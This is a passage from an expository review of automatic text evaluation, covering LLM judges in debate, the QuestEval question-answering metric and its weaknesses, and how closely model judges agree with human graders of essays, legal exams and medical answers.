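Some systems have judges read each other's reasons and revise their scores. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, compared this with a single judge on 600 Korean essays and 700 SummEval summaries. In the main version, one copy of a model had instructions to be strict and another to be lenient. They exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds, and the final score was their average. Another version gave both copies the same neutral instructions. The table averages the results for six models, on a scale from 1 to 5:

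| Procedure | Typical error, essays | Spearman, essays | Typical error, summaries | Spearman, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Strict and lenient, discussing | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two neutral judges, discussing | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

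Discussion between a strict and a lenient judge made the scores worse by both measures. The strict judge had more influence. On the essays, the strict judge alone averaged 0.75 points below the human scores and the lenient judge 0.09 above, which gives a midpoint of 0.33 below. After discussion, the scores averaged 0.59 below. The results were worse still when the judges shared only their reasons and not their scores.

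Two neutral judges did about as well as one on the summaries but worse on the essays, mostly because of one model, Gemma 3 12B. For Qwen3.5 27B, the largest Qwen model tested, neutral discussion improved both measures on both tasks. The lenient judge had low errors because single judges scored below the human graders on average, and leniency offset this. However, leniency also made their rankings slightly worse.

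Debate produced much larger gains in Yang and colleagues' study, but only when a weak judge debated a strong one. Qwen3 4B paired with GLM-5.1 gained 24 points on LLMBar between the first and last rounds, finishing at 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate may simply have replaced the weak judge's verdicts with the strong judge's. The software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and kept no log of these cases, so part of the gain may come from fixing unreadable output.

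## QuestEval: scoring a text by asking questions about it

QuestEval is an automatic metric that scores a summary by asking questions about its facts. It writes questions from the summary and from the source, answers each set from the other text, and combines the results into one score. In 2021 its scores agreed with expert scores on SummEval, the news summaries described earlier, much better than those of older metrics. The agreement was still weak, and small language models prompted as judges have since done better on the same data.

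Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) built QuestEval from language models that they trained for narrow tasks, such as writing and answering questions. No model reads a rubric or gives a rating. *QuestEval* also doesn't test whether summarising a text first helps a judge score it, because the summaries are themselves the texts being scored.

### From questions to a score

QuestEval combines two earlier metrics. QAGS writes questions from the summary and answers them from the source, which can expose false claims. SummaQA writes questions from the source and answers them from the summary, which can expose missing facts. QuestEval does both, in five steps:

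1. A program picks out the names and nouns in each text, such as "gluten". These are the answers.
2. For each answer, a model writes a matching question, such as "What traps the gas?"
3. A second model tries to answer each question from the text it came from. If it gets a different answer, the program drops the question.
4. The same model answers the summary's questions from the source, and the source's questions from the summary. It can also declare a question unanswerable.
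5. The program calculates precision (how much of the summary the source supports), recall (how much of the source's important content the summary covers) and an overall score.

Precision is the average match between the two answers to each of the n questions written from the summary:

Precision = (1/n) Σ F1(answer from source, answer from summary)

F1 measures the word overlap between two answers. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, so "carbon dioxide" and "carbon dioxide gas" score 4/5, or 0.8.

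Recall uses the questions written from the source:

Recall = Σ W(q)(1 − u(q)) / Σ W(q)

Here u(q) is the answering model's probability that the summary doesn't answer question q, and W(q) is the question's importance, from 0 to 1. To estimate importance, Scialom and colleagues trained another model on news articles with human-written summaries. A question counted as important if the human summary answered it.

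The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Score = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a summary can't score well by being accurate but nearly empty.

Suppose the source reads "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the gas. The oven sets the dough." The summary reads "Yeast gives off oxygen, which gluten traps." It gets the gas wrong and leaves out the oven. For simplicity, this example uses one question per fact, made-up importance weights, and a model that gives each question a probability of either 0 or 1 of being answerable.

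| Question | Answer from source | Answer from summary | Match (precision) | Importance | Answerable (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does yeast give off? | carbon dioxide | oxygen | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| What traps the gas? | gluten | gluten | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| What sets the dough? | the oven | none | not asked | 0.5 | 0 |

The summary never mentions the oven, so it produces only two questions, and precision is (0 + 1)/2, or 0.50. Recall is (0.9 + 0.6)/2.0, or 0.75. The score is 2 × 0.50 × 0.75/1.25, or 0.60.

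The false claim about oxygen earns full credit for recall, because recall measures only whether the summary gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. Scialom and colleagues deliberately accepted that some wrong answers would count, because word overlap would give no credit to a summary that wrote "ACL" where the source had "Association for Computational Linguistics".

That choice can give a summary a higher score with a false claim than without it. If the summary dropped the false claim and read only "Gluten traps the gas", precision would rise to 1, but recall would fall to 0.6/2.0, or 0.30, and the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.46. Precision is therefore worth checking separately when the main aim is to catch false claims.

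A person can trace a low QuestEval score to particular questions, which a single rating doesn't allow. Scialom and colleagues give the example "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?", written from the article about the Buckingham Palace guard who slipped. The answers show that one summary wrongly puts the ceremony at St James's Palace and another leaves out the place.

QuestEval should also be highly repeatable, since it uses the models' likeliest outputs instead of sampling.

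### Results on SummEval

Scialom and colleagues compared QuestEval's scores with the expert scores on SummEval's four qualities. They reported correlations multiplied by 100, so their main result of 33.5 is a Pearson correlation of 0.335. The table also includes BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. The averages are as published.

| Metric | References needed | Factual consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
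|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 11 | 0.181 | 0.201 | 0.149 | 0.356 | 0.222 |
| BERTScore | 11 | 0.203 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.179 | 0.118 |
| SummaQA | 0 | 0.083 | 0.080 | −0.029 | 0.262 | 0.099 |
| QAGS | 0 | 0.204 | 0.077 | 0.168 | 0.091 | 0.137 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0 | 0.465 | 0.140 | 0.309 | 0.222 | 0.284 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0 | 0.305 | 0.226 | 0.192 | 0.376 | 0.275 |
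| QuestEval, equal weights | 0 | 0.437 | 0.229 | 0.282 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| QuestEval, learned weights | 0 | 0.420 | 0.240 | 0.284 | 0.392 | 0.335 |

QuestEval's average correlation with human ratings is nearly three times BERTScore's when BERTScore has one reference summary, which is all that most large datasets provide. With 11 references, the gap is smaller, and more than half of it comes from factual consistency. On relevance, QuestEval leads ROUGE-1 with 11 references by only 0.036.

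Much of the improvement over QAGS seems to come from better models rather than from combining precision with recall. The precision-only version uses the same kind of questions as QAGS, yet its average correlation is 0.284, compared with 0.137 for QAGS. Adding recall and learned weights raises it to 0.335. The QAGS figures come from Scialom and colleagues' implementation, which may not match the original.

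Combining the two halves raises the average correlation but lowers the correlation with factual consistency from 0.465 to 0.420. The learned weights raise the correlation with relevance by 0.017, lower the correlation with factual consistency by the same amount, and raise the average by only 0.004. They do identify useful questions, though. The share of a source's questions that were both important and answered had a correlation of 0.376 with relevance, compared with −0.057 for the share that were answered but unimportant.

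Two changes to the models had small effects. Scialom and colleagues gave the answering model extra training in recognising unanswerable questions by pairing questions with unrelated paragraphs. Without it, the average correlation for the equal-weights version fell from 0.331 to 0.324. In a separate test, keeping 20 versions of each question instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.344 to 0.356, but this takes much longer to run, and Scialom and colleagues consider one version enough.

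None of QuestEval's questions is about fluency or organisation, so its correlations with fluency and coherence must be indirect. A garbled sentence might lead to questions that have no answer in the source, or the systems that got facts wrong might also have written worse.

The second test used QAGS-XSUM, a set of 239 summaries that reword their sources more freely. Three people had judged whether each was correct. QuestEval's correlation with their judgments was 0.290 with learned weights and 0.304 with equal weights, compared with 0.175 for QAGS and 0.132 for ROUGE-1. Precision alone again had the highest correlation, at 0.327, while recall alone reached only 0.139. With so few summaries, the 95% interval around 0.290 runs from about 0.17 to 0.40, so the ranking of QuestEval's versions is uncertain.

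### What a correlation of 0.335 means

Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of variance in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other can explain. QuestEval's average correlation of 0.335 with expert scores therefore explains about 11% of their variance, compared with about 5% for BERTScore with 11 references and 1% with one. QuestEval was a large improvement on a very low starting point, but it left most of the variation in expert scores unexplained.

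The same correlation also shows how little QuestEval helps to predict the score of one summary. The typical error of such a prediction is

typical error = s√(1 − r²)

where s is the standard deviation of the expert scores. With r at 0.335, the square root is 0.94. Predicting each expert score from QuestEval would therefore reduce the typical error by only 6%, compared with guessing the average score every time. If both sets of scores were roughly normal, QuestEval and the experts would put two summaries in the same order about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

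### Where the questions go wrong

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) is the most detailed study of errors in this kind of metric. Its metric, QAEval, generates questions from a human reference summary, answers them from the summary under evaluation, and averages how well the answers match the reference. One of the researchers also answered about 5,200 of the questions by hand. These questions came from the CNN/DailyMail news summaries in SummEval and from TAC 2008, where each summary covers several articles.

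The answering model was often wrong about whether a summary contained an answer. Its F1 score for this decision, which here balances missed answers against false ones, was 92 on the Wikipedia questions it had trained for, 75 on CNN/DailyMail and 52 on TAC 2008. Such errors can lower the score of a true statement. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *QAFactEval*, in which a summary correctly reports that a band will perform two shows. Their answering model finds no answer to "Who will perform two shows?" in the source, so the statement scores 0.

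Even when the model finds the right answer, its word-overlap score may be low. For one question about Lebanon, the expected answer was "The February assassination" and the model answered "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri". Both refer to the same event, but they share only the word "the". When the model and the researcher agreed that a question had an answer, the researcher judged the model's answer correct 86% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 84% on TAC 2008, but the average word-overlap scores were only 52 and 47 out of 100.

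Some later metrics compare the answers by meaning. *TRUE* (2022), a re-evaluation of methods for checking factual consistency, describes one called Q², in which another model decides whether the source's answer supports the summary's answer. This method should accept many paraphrases, though that model can make mistakes too.

The questions can also miss important information. If every answer is a noun phrase, the sentence "A Turkish novelist was arrested" produces a question about who was arrested, but none about the novelist's nationality. Human annotators marked the important information in 20 reference summaries, and Deutsch and colleagues checked how much of it their questions covered. Questions about noun phrases covered 91%, while questions about names covered only 57%. Even questions that cover the nouns can miss a wrong verb. If a source reads "Salt slows yeast" and the summary reads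 "Salt feeds yeast", the question "What does salt feed?" may well get the answer "yeast" from both.

Importance also depends on the reader. Scialom and colleagues note that the buyer and the seller may want different information from the same contract. QuestEval's weights reflect what news summary writers chose to include, so other uses would need different weights.

### Replacing the models with a person

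Deutsch and colleagues estimated how much the models' mistakes matter by having a person do the work of the answering model, the word-overlap check, or both. They then compared QAEval's scores with human scores for how well each summary met an information need (TAC 2008) or for relevance (CNN/DailyMail). The figures are Pearson correlations, computed across the summaries of each source and then averaged over sources.

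| Who answers | What checks the answers | TAC 2008 | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Word overlap | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Person | Word overlap | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Model | Person | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Person | Person | 0.58 | 0.22 |

On TAC 2008, the correlation nearly doubled when people did both steps, coming close to the 0.63 of the Pyramid Method, in which people identify the information that a summary shares with several references. On CNN/DailyMail, human work made almost no difference. None of the differences is statistically significant, because the test covered only 40 summaries from TAC 2008 and 160 from CNN/DailyMail.

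The CNN/DailyMail result is more relevant to QuestEval. If it holds in a larger test, better answering models alone would do little to improve agreement with people about the relevance of these summaries. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the summaries are too similar in content to rank easily, and that the answering model already made fewer mistakes on them. QAEval also used only one reference summary for each article, whose writer may have chosen different facts from the ones the experts valued.

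Like ROUGE, QAEval was much better at comparing whole systems than individual summaries. On the full CNN/DailyMail set, its correlation with human relevance scores was 0.30 for individual summaries and 0.82 for systems' average scores. Deutsch and colleagues attribute such gaps to the number of questions behind each score. On TAC, QAEval uses about 110 questions to score one summary and more than 5,000 to calculate a system's average.

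### Later tests of QuestEval

Fabbri, who also led the work on SummEval, tested QuestEval again with a different team. Their own metric, QAFactEval, asks questions only about the summary, because they argue that questions about the source mix factual consistency with relevance. The table compares the two metrics' Pearson correlations with human judgments of factual consistency:

| Collection | QuestEval | QAFactEval |
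|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| FRANK, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| FRANK, XSum part | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| QAGS, XSum part | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| XSF (also XSum summaries) | 0.45 | 0.29 |

QuestEval's result on SummEval nearly matches the original 0.420. Its 0.23 on the XSum part of QAGS is lower than the original 0.290 but within the margin of error. QAFactEval did better on five of the six collections. The exception is XSF, where people had marked individual words as wrong instead of judging whole sentences or summaries.

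Fabbri and colleagues also used each metric to classify summaries from six collections in the SummaC benchmark as factually consistent or inconsistent. QuestEval's balanced accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 77.8% for QAFactEval and 75.7% for a model that checks whether some sentence in the source supports each sentence of the summary. They chose QAFactEval's components using a separate part of the same benchmark, which may have given it some advantage.

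Experiments with QAFactEval suggest why QuestEval fell behind. Replacing QAFactEval's question writer with QuestEval's smaller one lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 67.0% on that separate part. Replacing its answering model with QuestEval's lowered accuracy only to 76.1%, although QAFactEval's original model still decided which questions were answerable. Using word overlap to compare answers lowered accuracy to 71.7%.

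This seems to conflict with Deutsch and colleagues' finding that QAEval's correlations were no higher with expert-written questions than with model-written ones. But QAFactEval and QAEval use the same question-writing model. A poor model can therefore make a metric much worse, while replacing a good one with an expert helps little. Both teams found that recognising unanswerable questions matters.

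*Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022) also retested QuestEval and found Pearson correlations between 0.19 and 0.46 on five collections. A single figure such as 0.42 is therefore a poor guide to how well the metric will do on new texts.

Later studies may also test a slightly different version of the metric. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) describes a version of QuestEval that compares answers by averaging word overlap, BERTScore and answerability, whereas the original formula for precision uses word overlap alone. It used only the questions written from the summary, since these correlate better with factual consistency.

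### QuestEval and language model judges

The closest comparison with prompted judges is *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), in which 16 small language models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored SummEval's 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. Like Scialom and colleagues, Laddha and colleagues report Pearson correlations with the expert scores, averaged over the four qualities.

| Scorer | Average Pearson correlation |
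|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.574 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.519 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.380 |
| QuestEval | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.333 |
| BERTScore, 11 references | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.016 |

Ten of the 16 judges did better than QuestEval. Phi-4's correlation corresponds to about 33% of the variance, three times QuestEval's share, and would reduce the typical prediction error by 18%, compared with 6% for QuestEval. But QuestEval did better than most of the judges with 3 billion parameters or fewer, even though the version that Fabbri and colleagues tested uses models of only 220 million parameters each to write and answer questions. Training for a narrow task can evidently make up for a much smaller size.

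The comparison is imperfect because Laddha and colleagues didn't run QuestEval, so the results come from two separate experiments. Scialom and colleagues don't say whether they calculated correlations across all the summaries at once or within each article. The close match with the later retest suggests they used all the summaries at once, as Laddha and colleagues appear to have done. SummEval has also been public since 2020, so the judges may have seen some of it in training.

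Phi-4 had the highest correlation of the 16 judges, but its scores typically differed from the experts' by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Results for coherence alone support the same conclusion. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested judges on SummEval with four numberings of the same five-point scale, such as 1 to 5 and 2 to 6. For the three judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the Pearson correlations ranged from 0.248 to 0.468, compared with QuestEval's 0.240. Changing the numbering from 1-to-5 to 2-to-6 lowered Qwen2.5 14B's correlation from 0.468 to 0.310. At its worst numbering, Qwen2.5 7B was practically level with QuestEval.

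Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, report an average correlation of 0.34 for Llama 3 8B with direct scoring. This isn't comparable to QuestEval's 0.335 because it is a Spearman correlation calculated within each article and then averaged over articles. By that measure, Llama 3 8B did no better than one version of BERTScore, which reached 0.35, far above BERTScore's Pearson figures in the QuestEval paper.

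*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.372 between 17 judge models' and people's estimates of the overall quality of each SummEval summary. These estimates combine all four qualities and correct for how harshly each rater scores. The human estimates include crowd workers as well as experts. With only the experts and the judges of at least 7 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation was 0.688. The choice of raters can therefore change the correlation by more than the gap between QuestEval and most of the judges.

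Correlations on ordinary summaries also don't show how easily someone could manipulate a metric. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that adding harmless, empty sentences to a summary raised its score on most of the automatic metrics it tested. A similar trick could raise a QuestEval score, because precision is an average over questions. In the bread example, adding one true statement that produces one question would raise precision from 1/2 to 2/3 and the score from 0.60 to 0.71, even though the summary would still contain the false claim about oxygen.

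The most robust method in that study was a prompted ChatGPT judge, but such judges may rely on knowledge from training instead of the source. If a source wrongly stated that yeast gives off oxygen, a judge might mark down a summary for repeating it, even though the summary would be factually consistent with its source. QuestEval should be less prone to this mistake because it takes its answers from the text it is given.

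## How closely do judges match human graders?

Language models agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with each other on some tasks, but on others they do little better than giving every answer the same grade. In a small study of Thai bar exam essays, models matched individual examiners about as closely as the examiners matched one another. On medical answers in French, the best judge agreed with a physician 78% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have agreed 70% of the time. Judges that give an answer the same score almost every time can still agree poorly with human graders.

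### Human graders disagree too

In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), reports that one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, against 0.96 for the average of all 17. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects what the graders agree on. German graders have shown similar disagreement. When 15 or 16 of them marked each of 15 law scripts, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

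Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose one grader's scores have a variance of 1, of which a share ρ comes from quality that all graders recognise and the rest is independent error. The average of k graders then has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, and its reliability is

ρ_k = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ at 0.58 and k at 17, this gives 0.96, as the study found. Another grader shares only the quality part with this average, so the correlation between them is

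r = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

A perfect judge, which always gives the shared quality score, would have a correlation of √ρ_k. For the law professors, the formulas give these results:

| Human score used for comparison | Its reliability | Correlation with another professor | Correlation with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One professor | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Average of 3 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
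| Average of 17 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

A judge exactly as good as one professor would therefore have a correlation of 0.75 with the full panel. This is higher than the 0.58 between two professors only because the panel's average is easier to match. Even a perfect judge could reach only 0.76 with a single professor.

Published comparisons often mix two standards, agreement with a single grader and agreement with the average of several. On BenGER, a collection of German legal case solutions, Nagl reports a correlation of 0.76 between a judge and the average of three reviewers, whose individual reliability was 0.63. Given that reliability, the expected correlation between a fourth reviewer and the same average is about 0.73, so the judge did about as well as another person would have. A fairer method is to compare the judge and each human grader with the same remaining graders, on the same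 answers.

### Twenty datasets at once

The broadest comparison is JUDGE-BENCH, from Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. It has 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-graded items, which 11 models also graded. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded scales and an average kappa of 0.28 on categories. These averages hide large differences between tasks:

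| Texts graded | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summaries, factual consistency (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Dialogue replies (Dailydialog) | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| English–German translations (2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue replies (Persona Chat) | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.61 |
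| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column compares one person's scores with the combined scores of all the graders. The combined score seems to include that person's own, which inflates the human standard. GPT-4o may therefore be closer to human level than it appears in the table.

The negative kappa on safety means that GPT-4o agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety guardrails, which led some models to refuse to answer. They replaced unusable answers with random ones, but that would pull kappa towards zero, not below it.

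No model was best at everything. On SummEval, for instance, Mixtral 8x22B had a correlation of 0.54 with human graders and GPT-4o had 0.35. All the models agreed better with non-experts than with experts, and better on text written by people than on text written by machines. Both patterns come from comparing different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain them. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher.

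### Student essays

Results for essays vary even more. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across 38 of them, and correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across another 22. Many results fell short of 0.70, the usual standard for automatic essay scoring. The upper ends of these ranges overstate typical agreement, because some studies report only their best result. Within a single study, Lee and colleagues found weighted kappas from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and essays.

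Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested newer models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Staff had already marked them from 0 to 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model on a fifth of the assignments, then used its best prompt on the remaining 608, with these results:

| University | Model | Spearman | Weighted kappa | Average error (points) | Same degree class |
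|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 5.0 | 59% |
| Cambridge | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 6.3 | 55% |
| Cambridge | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.48 | 5.1 | 62% |
| Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 5.9 | 48% |
| Nottingham | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.38 | 5.1 | 57% |
| Nottingham | GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 5.7 | 48% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 8.3 | 37% |
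| Manchester Metropolitan | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.32 | 8.6 | 34% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 35% |

Earlier studies of UK psychology degrees found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory courses. The models' correlations with human marks were within this range at Cambridge and just below it elsewhere. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from other assignments in the 1990s. Each assignment in this study has only one agreed mark, so nobody knows how closely a second marker would have matched it.

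All three models avoided extreme marks. On average, they gave about 12 points too many to work that staff had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class work. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because the assignments with the highest marks include some that the first marker overrated, and another marker would tend to give those lower marks. If two human markers' marks are equally spread and have a correlation of 0.6, a 10-point gap in one set predicts a 6-point gap in the other. A 10-point gap in the staff marks predicted a gap of only 2.5 to 3 points in the models' marks. The models' marks were also less spread out, with standard deviations between 46% and 83% of the human ones.

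One statistic is not enough to measure agreement with human graders. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7 and raised weighted kappa from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 points because it also enlarged mistakes on individual assignments.

Random variation explains little of the disagreement. Corsi and colleagues had the three models mark each of 165 assignments five times, and the reliability of repeated marks was between 0.97 and 1.00. Averaging the three models' marks did no better than using the best model alone. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared "errors" may be the human marker's, since the models could be right when all three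 disagree with a single marker.

### Bar exam answers

Unlike Corsi and colleagues' study, the Thai bar exam study has several people's scores for the same answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models scored 15 answers from 0 to 10. All used the same questions, official grading regulation and reference answers.

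Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three main models. Most of that gap comes from three answers to one question, which all reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law. The grading regulation gives 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it doesn't cover this omission.

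| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models agree with the majority of examiners, because 22 of the 26 models scored "in or near" the range of examiners B and C, and none reproduced A's reading. But "near" includes average scores as low as 5. The three models in the table averaged 5.9 on these answers, about as close to the average of all three examiners (5.1) as to the average of B and C (6.9), so their scores look as much like a compromise as like agreement with the majority.

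In the full set of scores for the 15 answers, the Pearson correlation averages 0.60 between two examiners and 0.63 between an examiner and one of the three main models. The average difference in score is 1.6 points between two examiners and 1.3 points between an examiner and a model. These models therefore matched the examiners about as well as the examiners matched each other. However, 15 answers is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

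### Medical answers

Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tested a simpler kind of grading. Five models each answered 100 medical questions in French, and a physician decided whether each answer was medically equivalent to a reference answer. Five judge models then made the same decision. The published figures imply that the physician accepted 150 of the 500 answers, which gives these results:

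| Judge | Agreement with physician | Acceptable answers passed (of 150) | Unacceptable answers passed (of 350) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 77.6% | 84 | 46 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.6% | 48 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 66 | 35 | 0.38 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.8% | 108 | 99 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 147 | 262 | 0.15 |
| Always "no" | 70.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.1 and MedGemma have similar kappas but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.1 rejected two thirds of the acceptable answers, while MedGemma passed more than a quarter of the unacceptable ones. A hospital screening for dangerous answers would prefer GPT-5.1, and a student using the judge for practice might prefer MedGemma.

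The researchers also trained Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest judge, on 184 labelled examples. Its agreement rose from 47.0% to 71.4%, mostly because it stopped passing nearly every answer. However, always answering "no" would give only slightly lower agreement. Its kappa of 0.36 is more informative, and is close to the kappas of much larger judges.

The human labels in this study are a weak standard for comparison. A second clinician labelled only ten of the answers and agreed on nine, and ten answers are too few to show how well any judge compares with another physician.

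### Repeatable scores, weak agreement

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* measures repeatability and agreement with humans on the same answers. GPT-2, a very small language model, answered 100 questions three times each, with different sampling settings. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both run locally, scored each answer three times with one rubric. The study compared their average scores with the human averages. Brackets show 95% intervals.

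| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.37) | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.41) |
| Average error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

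Llama repeated its scores more often, but its scores were further from the human scores by every measure. Averaging its three runs could barely reduce its error, because nearly all of that error was the same in each run. Llama changed its score on only about eight answers, but those changes were large. If one run differed from the other two in each case, the gap was typically about 22 points.

Disagreement among the human graders can't explain the judges' weak results, since the average correlation between any two graders' scores was 0.97. That is remarkably high for open-ended answers. GPT-2's output may have been so poor that the few good answers stood out, or the graders may have been less independent than the paper states. The paper doesn't say who they were.

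The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, well above either judge's correlation with people's scores. Agreement with people also depended on the type of question. Both judges did best on factual knowledge (0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen) and poorly on writing (0.16 and 0.13). On mathematics, Qwen reached 0.51 and Llama only 0.03. Each category has just 60 answers, so differences of about 0.2 could easily be chance.

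### What raises and lowers agreement

Telling the judge what a good answer to the question contains can help a lot. Nagl describes a test of GPT-5 on 71 criminal-law and 16 public-law scripts from Germany. Adding the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

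General criteria seem to help less. In Corsi and colleagues' prompt tests, the universities' full rubrics did not improve any model's accuracy and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. A rubric that rewards "critical analysis" gives a judge little information about what a particular essay should say. Clearer wording may not be enough either. Han and Kim's rewritten clauses made judges agree more with each other but not detectably more with people.

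Agreement also depends on the setting, even for the same subject and models. The average error of the three models' combined marks was 3.1 points higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues calculate that differences in the mix of weak and strong work account for only 0.4 points of that gap. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking. In the medical study, agreement varied with the model that wrote the answers, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini missed more of the acceptable answers from a model that wrote concisely.

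Finally, agreement depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the human scores were perfect, a judge's correlation with them would be

r = √(V / (V + v))

where V is the variance in quality between answers and v is the variance of the judge's errors. With v at 0.5, a varied set of answers with V at 1 gives 0.82, and a more uniform set with V at 0.25 gives 0.58. The judge is equally accurate in both cases. Comparing QuestEval's 0.335 on SummEval with GPT-5.4's 0.67 at Cambridge therefore says little about which is the better grader.

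### Why the usual reliability formulas can fail

This dependence on the answers also affects the formulas that exam designers use to check a test without knowing the correct scores. They belong to classical test theory, which treats each score as a true score plus error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines three of them. The simplest is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, for answers marked against K yes-or-no criteria:

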